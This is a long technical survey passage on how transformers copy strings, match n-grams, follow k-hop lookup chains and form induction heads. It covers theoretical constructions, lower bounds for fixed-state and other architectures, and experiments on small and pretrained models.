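Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, construct a two-layer transformer that copies this way. Its prompt consists of a BOS token, the string, and a marker after which the copy begins. They use "n-gram" for the *n* tokens that have to match, so the lookup has order *n*. Take the string *abacb* with *n* = 2:

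| Position in the string | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | *a* | *b* | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| Two tokens before it | | | *ab* | *ba* | *ac* |

If the copy so far is *aba*, it ends in *ba*. That pair comes just before position 4, so the next token is *c*. Matching only the final *a* would leave a choice between *b* and *c*.

### Building the copier

The first layer collects the last *n* tokens using heads with limited windows. A head with a window of 2 gives equal weight to the current token and the one before it, and ignores earlier tokens. Jelassi and colleagues call this scheme Hard-ALiBi, after ALiBi, a positional encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

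The network recovers the individual tokens by subtraction. After *aba*, the head with a window of 2 returns half *a* and half *b*. Doubling this and subtracting the current token, *a*, leaves the previous token, *b*. A head with a window of 3 gives the token before that in the same way.

Every position then stores the *n* tokens before it as a key and the last *n* tokens, including its own, as a query. In the second layer, one head with no positional encoding finds the key that matches the query and copies the token at that position. The first *n* tokens of the copy have no full n-gram to match, so the network copies them by position, matching distance from the copy marker to distance from the BOS token.

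The construction saves width by giving each token a short code instead of a one-hot vector. A code of five signs, each plus or minus, is enough to distinguish 26 letters. Two different letters can share four of the five signs, so a near match may score only 0.4 less than a full match. Multiplying the scores by about 31 still gives the full match 99% of the softmax weight among 2,000 positions.

For a vocabulary of *D* tokens, the theorem shows that a two-layer transformer of width O(*n* log *D*) can copy strings of up to *D*^*n* tokens. For any distribution of strings, its error rate is at most the probability that a string contains the same n-gram twice. With *D* fixed, the maximum string length grows exponentially with the width.

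### How often an n-gram repeats

In a uniformly random string, any two positions begin the same *n* tokens with probability 1/*D*^*n*, even if the two stretches overlap. A string of length *L* has fewer than *L*² pairs of positions, so the probability of a repeat is less than

$$\frac{L^2}{D^n}$$

For 26 letters and 1,000 tokens, this bound is 2.2 at *n* = 4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. About two thirds of random strings contain a repeated 4-gram. The bound falls to 8% at *n* = 5 and 0.3% at *n* = 6, and the actual probabilities are about half as large because there are only about *L*²/2 pairs of positions.

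One repeated n-gram is enough to cause a copying error. Suppose the same n-gram occurs twice, followed by *x* the first time and *y* the second. When the copy reaches the first occurrence, *x* and *y* tie with one match each. If the network chooses *x*, the copy adds another example of the n-gram followed by *x*. At the second occurrence, *x* has two matches and *y* only one, so the network wrongly outputs *x* again.

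### Why a fixed-size memory is not enough

Recurrent networks, linear attention models and state-space models such as Mamba keep a fixed-size memory, or state, as they read. Jelassi and colleagues prove that no such model can copy random strings that contain more information than its state can hold.

Suppose the state has *b* bits and can therefore take 2^*b* different values. Once the model has read the copy marker, its entire output depends only on its state, so it can produce at most 2^*b* different copies. There are *D*^*L* equally likely strings, and each possible output is correct for only one of them. The proportion of strings it copies correctly is therefore at most

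$$\frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

A random string of 1,000 letters holds about 4,700 bits. A model with a 4,690-bit state would copy fewer than one in 1,000 such strings correctly, however many parameters it had. Transformers avoid this limit because they keep vectors for every earlier token, so their memory grows with the text.

In practice, strings are often too short to reach the bound. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. We therefore can't infer from the theorem whether fixed-state models will have trouble copying strings of ordinary length.

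### Training tests from 2024

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters, and an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network) of about 40 million, to copy random strings of letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the best fixed-state model needed roughly 100 times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM never learned the task. On strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed only about 10 times as many.

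A lack of storage can't explain this gap. The Mamba model had 24 layers of width 1,024 and a state dimension of 32, so its state held at least 780,000 numbers, while a random string of 300 letters needs only about 1,400 bits. Mamba was slow to learn how to store and retrieve the string.

The researchers then trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The fixed-state models failed on strings only slightly longer than those in training. The transformers' accuracy fell more gradually, at a rate that depended on their positional encoding. Transformers with ALiBi or no positional encoding did much better than those with RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position and is used in most current language models. Transformers with Hard-ALiBi copied almost perfectly up to 1,000 tokens.

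In a related task, the model receives a string and an n-gram from it, and must output the tokens that follow the n-gram in the string. When the n-gram comes after the string, the model has to store the whole string, and fixed-state models did badly on strings longer than those in training. A small memory is enough when the n-gram comes first, because the model can ignore everything until it finds a match. Fixed-state models then generalized perfectly and beat the transformers with ALiBi or no positional encoding.

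### Evidence for matching five tokens

To find out how the Hard-ALiBi transformer copies, Jelassi and colleagues tested it on random strings in which they replaced one n-gram with a duplicate of another. Accuracy stayed about the same for duplicates of up to four tokens and began to drop at five. A network that matches five tokens would behave like this, because the fifth token back distinguishes two copies of a 4-gram but not of a 5-gram.

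This is better evidence about the mechanism than high accuracy alone, because a network that copied by position would be unaffected by duplicates, and one that matched only three tokens would already fail with duplicated three-token sequences. The transformer's accuracy at different lengths was also close to that of a perfect 5-gram matcher.

However, the test doesn't show which circuit the model uses. The model might gather the tokens over several layers instead of one, or combine n-gram matching with positional information too weak to break a tie. The match length of five may also come partly from the architecture. The best model had six heads with limited windows, the longest covering six tokens, so matches of about this length were easy to build. The researchers tested only the Hard-ALiBi model, and a transformer with another positional encoding could use a different match length or method.

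### When copying extends to longer strings

No fixed *n* works for every string. With 26 letters, any string of more than about 12 million letters must repeat a 5-gram, and ordinary text repeats phrases much sooner. A network that copies arbitrary strings of any length therefore needs another way to track its position in the string.

Huang and colleagues make the same distinction in their theory of length generalization. If every token in the string is unique, an ordinary induction head can copy it, and they prove that their idealized learner generalizes to longer strings. For arbitrary strings, they prove that no single solution meets the requirements of their guarantee.

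Their proof resembles the one for fixed-state models. The networks their guarantee covers can use position only through fixed offsets and periodic patterns, so the keys in the original string fall into a fixed number of groups, and a later position needs only a summary of each group. For a string of *N* tokens, these summaries together take a number of bits proportional to log *N*, which is too few to specify an arbitrary string. A network can still copy strings up to any given maximum length, but some property of the network, such as its depth, precision or number of heads, has to grow with that length.

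Experiments match this prediction. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of length test on copying as on formal languages, and their models generalized when tokens were unique but failed when tokens could repeat. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* had reported the same pattern. Hard-ALiBi's success at 1,000 tokens is compatible with these results, because random strings over 26 letters often repeat single letters but rarely repeat a sequence of five.

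Longer strings of unique tokens need a larger vocabulary, but C-RASP assumes a fixed one. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses an extension of C-RASP that allows the vocabulary to grow. Huang and colleagues also left open how long the training strings need to be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) give the first numerical bounds in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They prove that a transformer generalizes once the training strings are long enough to reproduce its internal behaviour on longer strings.

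### Does pretraining remove the limit?

Language models train on far more text than these small models, and much of it contains repeated phrases. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such training overcomes the difficulty. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters copied strings of up to 50 characters almost perfectly, with or without repeats.

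The researchers then had the models copy randomized paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, meaningless placeholder text, each about 500 tokens long. They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it at different places in the paragraph. When a copy went wrong, the error almost always began at an ambiguous token, as we would expect if the models copy by matching. This evidence is weaker if most tokens are ambiguous, which may be the case because Lorem Ipsum has a small vocabulary. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly.

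Veitsman and colleagues ran a stronger test on a pretrained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on ten copying and lookup tasks with inputs of up to 100 tokens, then tested it on inputs of up to 200. It generalized perfectly on the six tasks that have C-RASP programs and lost accuracy on the other four, including copying with repeats. It also lost accuracy when it had to find the last occurrence of a token and copy what followed, though it generalized when it had to find the first occurrence. Pretraining therefore did not remove the limit in this model. The limit could matter less for a model trained on very long texts, which might rarely be given a string longer than those it has seen.

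They also found that pretrained models were worse at copying backwards than forwards, although the theory predicts no difference. Copying backwards uses heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token and output the token before it. Disabling these heads ruined backward copying but hardly affected forward copying, and disabling induction heads did the opposite. Fine-tuning strengthened the heads used for the task and largely removed the asymmetry.

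### Copying errors in 2026 models

Newer and much larger models still make copying errors. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1,000-token strings, made by repeating a block of 4 to 10 tokens and then flipping some tokens at random. All three models copied less accurately when more of the repeated blocks were left intact.

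They also tested strings of only two symbols, for which n-gram matching needs a much larger *n*. For uniformly random strings of 1,000 tokens, the bound *L*²/2^*n* falls below 1% only when *n* reaches 27. Wen and colleagues' strings included more repetition than random strings do, and the models often failed on them.

Some copying errors have causes other than ambiguous matches. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that training minimizes the average loss per token, which doesn't guarantee that a long output is exactly right. If a model copies each token correctly with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, it copies a 1,000-token string without error only 37% of the time.

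Models were also unreliable at copying passages from contracts exactly in *When Copying Is Hard* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced 56% of the passages exactly. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reproduced 16% by default, but 96% when it was fine-tuned and used with a decoding method designed for copying. This suggests that its low default score was mainly due to how it was trained and used rather than its size.

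### Copying by position instead

Copying by position would avoid ambiguous matches, but the distance from each token in the copy to its original depends on the length of the string. A head that learns to look back 51 tokens therefore works for strings of only one length. Wen and colleagues solve this by arranging the text in a grid, with a new row after each line break. If the original and the copy are on consecutive lines, the required token is always at the same column offset in the previous row. One-layer models with this encoding perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times the training length.

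*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-layer construction that copies every string up to a chosen maximum length, including a string of identical tokens, and then stops. Stopping is a separate difficulty. When copying a string of 500 *a*'s, for example, the most recent tokens are the same after 499 letters as after 500. Jelassi and colleagues' theorem does not address stopping because it covers only the first *L* tokens of the output.

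In the first layer, each head attends to the nearest marker, which is the BOS token in the original and the copy marker in the copy. The head rotates the vector it retrieves by an angle that depends on the distance to the marker and repeats after a prime number of steps, so the result gives the remainder when the distance is divided by that prime. With the primes 3, 5 and 7, a distance of 23 gives remainders of 2, 3 and 2, and no other number below 105 gives the same three. The second layer uses the remainders to find the next position in the original, or the end marker.

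Each head only has to distinguish a few angles, so the numbers need little precision. For a maximum length *N*, the construction uses O(log log *N*) bits per number and a width of O(log *N* / log log *N*).

Guo and colleagues also prove that some transformers can't do this at any width. These models have no positional information except a term in the attention scores that stops changing beyond some distance, and they add the attention terms one at a time, rounding after each addition. Such a sum eventually stops changing. In a format with 11 significant bits, for example, repeatedly adding 1 stops at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back to 2,048. After enough identical tokens, one more no longer changes the prediction, so a model that has copied them all correctly outputs another instead of stopping.

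The result covers transformers that use either no positional encoding or Hard-ALiBi with limited windows, provided that depth times 2^*p*, where *p* is the number of bits of precision, grows more slowly than *N*. It doesn't cover models with RoPE, although they also failed on long repeated strings in the paper's experiments. Leading language models make similar errors, often running past the end of a long repeated block or stopping too early, but the theorem doesn't show that the cause is the same.

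Guo and colleagues trained models with these rotations, and the models copied strings almost perfectly up to length 5,005, the product of the primes 5, 7, 11 and 13. Accuracy on random and moderately repetitive strings dropped sharply just beyond that length, where the remainders start to repeat. This drop at exactly the predicted length is strong evidence that the trained models use the remainders.

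### Fixed-state and hybrid models after pretraining

The gap between transformers and fixed-state models also appears after pretraining. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar size, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on the same text. The smallest transformer copied long passages of web text better than the largest Mamba, although the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text. Shuffling the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, hurt the Mamba models more. The smallest transformer was also better at looking up a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries.

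Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, separate the effect of storage from that of training. They trained single-layer models to copy random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096, and the models copied about one token correctly for every 30 values in the state. A token from this vocabulary holds 12 bits, while 30 values hold 480 bits even at 16-bit precision. The models therefore copied only about a fortieth of what the counting bound allows, but their capacity grew in proportion to the size of the state.

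They then compared two pretrained language models of about 340 million parameters, one with softmax attention and one with DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Both received the correct earlier tokens at every step, so one mistake couldn't cause others. At 2,048 tokens, the softmax model predicted 95.4% of the copied tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. DeltaNet could predict about half the tokens without having seen the original, so it made little use of the original.

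After fine-tuning on copying, DeltaNet reached 99.8% accuracy at 4,096 tokens with the same state size, so its original failure was due to training, not a lack of memory. However, its accuracy on text it had not seen before fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. On longer strings, fine-tuned DeltaNet had 62% accuracy at 16,384 tokens, while the softmax model, which used RoPE, fell to 3% at 8,192. The advantage of transformers in the 2024 length tests therefore doesn't hold for every training method and positional encoding.

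Many recent models combine both types of layer. *Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou et al., 2026) trained models of about 150 to 160 million parameters to find a pair of tokens and output the three tokens that followed it. Hybrids of Mamba and attention needed fewer training examples than models with either type alone. After training on inputs of up to 100 tokens, the hybrids stayed nearly perfect on longer inputs, and their accuracy declined only near 1,000 tokens. When the pair occurred several times with different continuations, the transformer and the hybrid with alternating layers chose each continuation about equally often, as expected if all exact matches score the same.

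Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested which part of a pretrained hybrid model retrieves information. They ran Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B on a text, then kept either the stored attention vectors or the recurrent state and reset the other. With only the attention vectors, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at retrieving items from the text. With only the recurrent state, they got none right. The pattern reversed when the models were instructed to answer in a particular language, an instruction they rarely followed without the recurrent state.

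Resetting one part creates a combination that never occurs in normal use, and this alone might cause failures. The researchers therefore also combined the attention vectors from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the value from the first text in the language specified in the second.

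## Following a chain of lookups

A network that copies a string outputs a token after every lookup, so each lookup can start from the last output. In *k-hop lookup*, the network has to do *k* lookups, or hops, before it outputs anything, and each one starts where the last one landed (*k* counts hops here, not matched tokens). In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) build each hop from the single-token lookup, but have it return a position instead of a token. The hop finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and returns the position just after it. The answer is the token at the position reached after *k* hops, or a blank if any hop fails because the current token has no earlier occurrence.

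Take the string *cdbcaba*, starting from the final *a* at position 7:

1. The last earlier *a* is at position 5, so the first hop lands on position 6, which holds *b*.
2. The last *b* before that is at position 3, so the second hop lands on position 4, which holds *c*.
3. The last *c* before that is at position 1, so the third hop lands on position 2, which holds *d*.

The three-hop answer is *d*.

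### Doubling the number of hops

The obvious solution uses one layer for each hop plus one extra, so *k* hops take *k* + 1 layers. The first two layers are an ordinary induction circuit, which makes the first hop from every position at once. After layer 2, position 7 stores 6, position 6 stores 4, and position 4 stores 2. In layer 3, position 7 attends to position 6 and copies the 4. In layer 4, position 7 attends to position 4 and copies the 2.

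This solution doesn't use most of what layer 3 has computed. In that layer, every position made its second hop, not just position 7. In layer 4, position 7 can therefore attend to the position it reached after two hops and copy where that position landed after its own two hops, which takes position 7 to four hops. In general, if every position stores where it lands after *j* hops, one more layer gives 2*j* hops, because each position can attend to the place where it landed and copy the location stored there.

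For *k* = 8, we can extend the string to *highfgefdecdbcaba*. From the final *a* at position 17, the chain visits positions 16, 14, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, so the answer is the *i* at position 2. Layer 1 copies the previous token to each position as usual, and then position 17 does the following:

| Layer | Attends to position | Copies | Hops so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16, the position's own number | 1 |
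| 3 | 16 | 14, its one-hop landing | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | 10, its two-hop landing | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 2, its four-hop landing | 8 |

This takes five layers instead of nine. For 1,024 hops, it takes 12 instead of 1,025.

Sanford and colleagues' theorem gives a depth of ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. Each layer has one head, and the width is constant. For a text of *N* tokens, each number needs about log *N* bits, and the vocabulary can have up to *N* tokens. The network finds a stored position number by placing the positions on a circle, as Hampe and colleagues do with tokens, so here too the scores need a large multiplier that depends on *N*. The theorem also lets the network compute any function at a single position, however large an MLP that would take.

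For powers of two, the formula agrees with the example. For other values of *k*, the printed proof is one layer short. At *k* = 3 the formula gives three layers, but after layer 3 each position has made at most two hops. Rounding log₂ *k* up instead fixes this, if each position stores where it lands after two consecutive numbers of hops. For *k* = 5, each position stores where it lands after 1 and 2 hops by the end of layer 3, and after 2 and 3 hops by the end of layer 4. Layer 5 combines the 2 and 3 hops to make 5.

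### A lower bound that depends on a conjecture

Sanford and colleagues prove that no other construction could use far fewer layers, under an assumption about *massively parallel computation*, a model of a large computer cluster in which each machine can store only a small part of the input. In each round, every machine can do any calculation on its own data and then exchange a limited amount of data with the others.

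Suppose the cluster is given an unordered list of links between nodes and has to determine whether the nodes form one ring or two rings of half the size. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so no small part of the list is enough to tell them apart. The cluster can follow the links all the way round by doubling, which takes about log *n* rounds for *n* nodes. The *one-versus-two-cycle conjecture* is that no method can solve the problem in substantially fewer rounds.

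The proof connects this problem to transformers in two steps. First, a cluster can simulate each layer of a transformer in a constant number of rounds, using a machine for every pair of tokens. Second, a cluster can quickly turn a list of *k* links into a string for *k*-hop lookup. Each link becomes nine tokens, arranged so that two hops move along the link in either direction. Since hops only go backwards in the text, the string repeats the list *k*/2 times. Starting from node 1, *k* hops then cover *k*/2 links, which lead back to node 1 if there are two rings and to the opposite side if there is one. A transformer that did *k*-hop lookup in far fewer than log *k* layers would therefore let a cluster solve the problem in fewer rounds than the conjecture allows.

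Besides the conjecture, this bound requires the width times the number of heads to grow more slowly than *k*, because a wide enough network could collect the whole text at one position and use the MLP to compute the answer there. The number of hops must also grow with the text, up to about the square root of its length, since the string in the proof has about 4.5*k*² tokens. Under these conditions, depth must grow at least in proportion to log *k*, but this doesn't imply that eight hops need exactly five layers.

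### A bound without a conjecture, for a harder task

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a lower bound for multi-layer transformers that doesn't rely on an unproven assumption. Earlier unconditional bounds covered only one layer. For example, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) show that a small one-layer transformer can't compose two functions, which it would need to do to find someone's grandparent from a list of parents. In *k*-hop lookup, a small one-layer transformer can't do even the first hop. Rajaraman and colleagues derive their bound on the number of heads for longer chains by encoding *k* + 1 bits in a string so that *k* + 1 hops reveal whether the number of 1s is odd.

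Chen and colleagues extend the result on composition to any fixed number of layers, but their functions take an extra argument at almost every step. The network has to compute

$$i_1 = z_1(z_0), \quad i_2 = z_2(w_1, i_1), \quad i_3 = z_3(w_2, i_2), \;\ldots$$

The prompt lists the functions in reverse order and puts the extra arguments *w* at the end. Because of the causal mask, the positions that hold the functions can't attend to these arguments, so those positions can't combine two steps in advance, as doubling requires. Without the mask, doubling works, and about log *L* layers are enough for *L* functions.

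The proof treats each layer as a round of messages between people who each hold one function, much like Alice and Bob in the one-layer argument. After every round, the people later in the prompt still can't tell apart a large set of possible functions. After *L* rounds, some of the remaining possibilities have different correct answers, so the last person can't always be right.

For *L* functions and a prompt of *n* tokens, a transformer with *L* layers fails whenever the product of heads, width and precision is at most *n* to the power 2^(−4*L*). With *L* + 1 layers, the product needs to grow only like a power of log *n*. The theorem shows that an extra layer can greatly reduce the width needed, but the bound is far from practical sizes. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so with a million tokens the bound rules out only products up to about 1.06.

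The theorem can't carry over unchanged to *k*-hop lookup, because doubling needs far fewer than *k* layers. An unconditional bound that grows with log *k* might still exist, but *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) says this question is apparently still open for a task that directly matches *k*-hop reasoning. The paper's own lower bound applies only to transformers with restricted attention patterns.

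### Architectures that lose the advantage

Sanford and colleagues also prove that several alternatives to standard transformers can't use doubling efficiently. They imagine dividing the text into *k* blocks and giving each block to a different person. Each hop leads from one block to the block before it, but in every round the people must speak in the order of the text. By the time the person with the last block works out the first hop, the person with the block before it has already spoken, so the second hop has to wait for the next round. This is a version of *pointer chasing*, a well-studied problem, and it takes at least *k* rounds unless the messages have at least about *N*/*k*⁶ bits.

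A layer of a recurrent network amounts to one such round, because all information about earlier tokens passes through its state from left to right. This argument also covers state-space models such as Mamba. Similar arguments work for two cheaper forms of attention. *Kernel attention* compresses all the keys and values into a small matrix, while *windowed attention* allows each token to attend only to nearby tokens and to a few fixed positions. The table leaves out constant factors in the last column:

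| Architecture | Needs at least | Unless this is at least *N*/*k*⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | *k* layers | State size |
| Kernel attention with *m*′ features | *k* layers | Width × *m*′ × heads × precision |
| Window of *w* tokens, plus every *g*-th token | *k* layers | (*w* + *N*/(*gk*)) × width × heads × precision |
| One-layer transformer with a chain of thought | *k* extra tokens | Width × heads × precision |

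In the last row, the model writes intermediate tokens before its answer. A number of tokens proportional to *k* is also enough. A small one-layer transformer that writes *L* intermediate steps can solve Chen and colleagues' task, while a small *L*-layer transformer that doesn't write them fails.

These results show that the architectures scale differently, but *k*⁶ grows so fast that they apply mainly to short chains in very long texts. With eight hops and a million tokens, *N*/*k*⁶ is less than 4, so the results can't explain why a particular recurrent model fails at eight hops.

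Attention can use less computation without losing the advantage. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast attention mechanisms*, study approximate-nearest-neighbour attention, in which each query attends only to keys similar to it. Hash functions sort the keys into buckets so that similar vectors usually share a bucket. The model looks in a few buckets instead of comparing every pair of tokens, so its running time can grow more slowly than the square of the text length. Following a chain requires only exact matches, which this method can find.

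Liu and colleagues prove that such a model can do *k*-hop lookup with a number of layers proportional to log *k*. However, its width and number of heads grow as a small power of the text length, whereas the standard construction has one head and constant width. Their experiment on this task covers only one hop, so only the proof supports the advantage on longer chains. They trained a two-layer model with softmax attention on texts of 100 tokens, then converted it to the new kind of attention. The converted model got about one answer in ten wrong at best.

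### How far trained models get

Sanford and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers with 2 to 6 layers, four heads per layer and a width of 128. Each input was a number *k* from 0 to 16, followed by 99 random letters from a four-letter alphabet, where no letter appeared twice in a row. The models had to output the *k*-hop answer at every position. Training took 100,000 steps, with 32 new inputs at each step.

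| Layers | Limit with one hop per layer | Limit with doubling | Longest chain learned with low error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 16 | 16 (the longest tested) |

The results match the doubling construction closely. They also suggest that rounding up is correct, because the formula that rounds down would allow four layers to handle seven hops.

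These limits are not strict, however. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer. Even the narrower models had more coordinates per position than there were tokens in the input, so they may have collected many tokens at one position and done part of the computation in the MLPs. Most hops are also short because there are only four letters.

To see how the models found the answer, the researchers compared each head's attention with the positions a chain reaches after many different numbers of hops. In the construction for 16 hops, layer 1 attends to the previous token, and layers 2 to 6 attend to the positions reached after 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops. In the trained six-layer model, one head in layer 1 attended to the previous token, and heads in the next five layers mostly attended to the positions reached after 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops. In the four-layer model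 on four-hop chains, the pattern was 1, 1 and 2 hops, exactly as in the construction. On 16-hop chains, the same model got 61% of the tokens wrong, and no head beyond layer 2 clearly matched any number of hops.

I think this is stronger evidence than most attention maps provide. A head can attend reliably to the eight-hop landing only if earlier layers have computed its position, and one hop per layer would be too slow. But the detailed comparison for 16 hops uses only one input, and the broader measurements use ten per task. The researchers also did not disable any heads to test whether the model's answers depended on them. The 3 in place of a 4 suggests that the model combines hops in a slightly different way, which is easy with four heads per layer.

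Models can also learn to follow short chains without doubling. With 1,000 training inputs, the models overfitted, but the six-layer model still did far better than the four-layer model on three hops. In layers 4, 5 and 6, its heads attended to the positions reached by one hop, which suggests that it made one hop at a time. With 3,000 inputs, the models did almost as well as with unlimited data.

In the more recent *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, four-layer transformers of width 256 learned one hop but not two or three, although four layers are enough for both. The researchers trained on each task separately, with up to 65,536 examples. Sanford and colleagues instead trained their models on chains of every length up to 16, which may have made the longer ones much easier to learn.

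### Learning from shorter chains first

In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove that training on shorter chains can make an enormous difference on a related task. The prompt lists *k* permutations (rearrangements) of *N* items, and the model has to apply them in turn, alternating with *k* hidden permutations that it can learn only from training. An everyday example is a prompt that states that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then asks when John plays. The model has to know from training that quarterbacks play football.

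Doubling solves this task with log₂ *k* + 1 layers when *k* is a power of two. But Wang and colleagues prove that learning the task from *k*-step examples alone requires data or computation that grows exponentially with *k*. Their proof covers learners that use only approximate averages over the data, a common way to model gradient descent. Learning is hard because partial solutions are uncorrelated with the final answer, so they give no signal of progress during training.

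When training includes shorter chains, the required data grow only as a polynomial in *N* and *k*. Training starts with chains of one lookup, then moves to 2, 4, 8 and so on. At each stage, one gradient step trains the next layer where to attend, and another adjusts the output. Mixing all these lengths from the start also works, because the layers still learn in order. Until a layer attends to the right place, it only passes on an average over the whole prompt, which gives the next layer no training signal.

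In an experiment that followed the proof's setup, a five-layer model learned chains of 16 steps perfectly in five stages. Wang and colleagues also trained a more standard transformer, with MLPs and layer normalization, on chains of four steps. It learned the task from 100,000 examples when some had one step, some two and some four, but not when all the examples had four. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) describes a more general curriculum algorithm, built around a simpler learner. The data it needs grows more slowly than any power of the number of steps.

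The proof by Wang and colleagues assumes much of the solution by fixing the value matrices to those of the construction, so training only has to find where to attend. If these matrices started at zero and training could change them, their average gradient would also be zero. The transformer in the proof also has no causal mask. The exponential lower bound depends on the hidden permutations, whereas in *k*-hop lookup all the information is in the prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training on *k*-hop lookup needs shorter chains, although Wang and colleagues note that Sanford and colleagues found training difficult without shorter chains.

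## What pretrained language models do with n-grams and induction

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a task and trained a small model on it. A pretrained language model is trained only to predict the next token in natural text, so if it counts n-grams or copies by induction, it learned to because this helped with prediction. The evidence that language models use these mechanisms varies in strength. As with the small models, predictions that match an n-gram model's or attention maps that look like induction don't show how much the model depends on the mechanism. Removing the heads involved tests this directly, although other heads may then compensate.

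### Agreement with n-gram counts

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how well counts from the training data describe a transformer's predictions. The main model had 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

Each of Nguyen's rules looks at up to seven recent tokens. It can keep a token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. After *the tired dog*, one rule uses the tokens that followed *the tired dog* in the training data. Another drops *tired* and uses what followed *the dog*, while a third uses what followed *the*, any token, and then *dog*. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The table gives the percentage of cases where that rule and the model had the same most likely token:

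| Rules allowed | Up to 1 token | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | Up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the longest context found in the training data | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| Any number of the most recent tokens | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| The same, with dropped tokens | 30.0 | 53.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| The same, with dropped tokens and wildcards | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |

With a slightly different measure of closeness, the highest figure rises to 79%. A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia reached 68%.

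These percentages are high partly because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction. The first two rows use the same kind of counts, so the nine-point gap between them at seven tokens comes entirely from choosing the context length with hindsight. With several hundred rules in the full set, some may also match by luck. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because the method doesn't predict which rule will fit. The 56.7% in the first row is the fairest measure of how well a single n-gram method predicts the model's choice.

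Nguyen also trained the model five times, with the data in a different order each time. When the five models' predictions for a context agreed closely, some rule usually fitted them well, even if the context was rare in the training data.

During training, the model's predictions first moved closer to the rules of every length. Later they moved away from rules with four or fewer tokens but kept moving closer to those with six or seven. This resembles the progress from order 0 to higher orders in small models trained on Markov chains, but here the counts come from the training data, not the prompt. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training. The correlation of Pythia's predictions with bigram and trigram probabilities peaks around step 1,000 and then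 falls.

There is also some evidence of n-gram knowledge inside the networks. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites earlier research on OPT, another family of language models, that found neurons sensitive to only a few specific n-grams. Larger models had more of these neurons. They resemble the hidden units in Svete and Cotterell's construction, each of which responds to one history.

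### The sudden appearance of induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Anthropic, 2022) studied 34 transformers at many points in training. The paper defines an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. During the second copy, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token in the first copy, and its output must make that token more likely.

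In every model with more than one layer, such heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (as a geometric average).

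After this window, the models were better at completing *Dursleys* in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name had already appeared. They were worse at predicting *Potter* in the first occurrence of *Mrs Potter*, because *Dursley* had followed *Mrs* both times before. An induction head would cause both changes.

Two things that happen at the same time may have a common cause, so the researchers also changed the architecture to let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one. This puts the token to match and the token to copy at the same position, which a small single layer can't otherwise do. One-layer models then showed the improvement they had lacked, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the improvement, at least in small models.

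The researchers also removed individual heads and found that, in small models without MLPs, almost all of the improvement between positions 50 and 500 depended on induction heads. They did not run this test on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so they had only correlational evidence that induction might explain most in-context learning in those models. They also noted that models might learn many ways to combine heads across layers at this stage, of which induction is only one.

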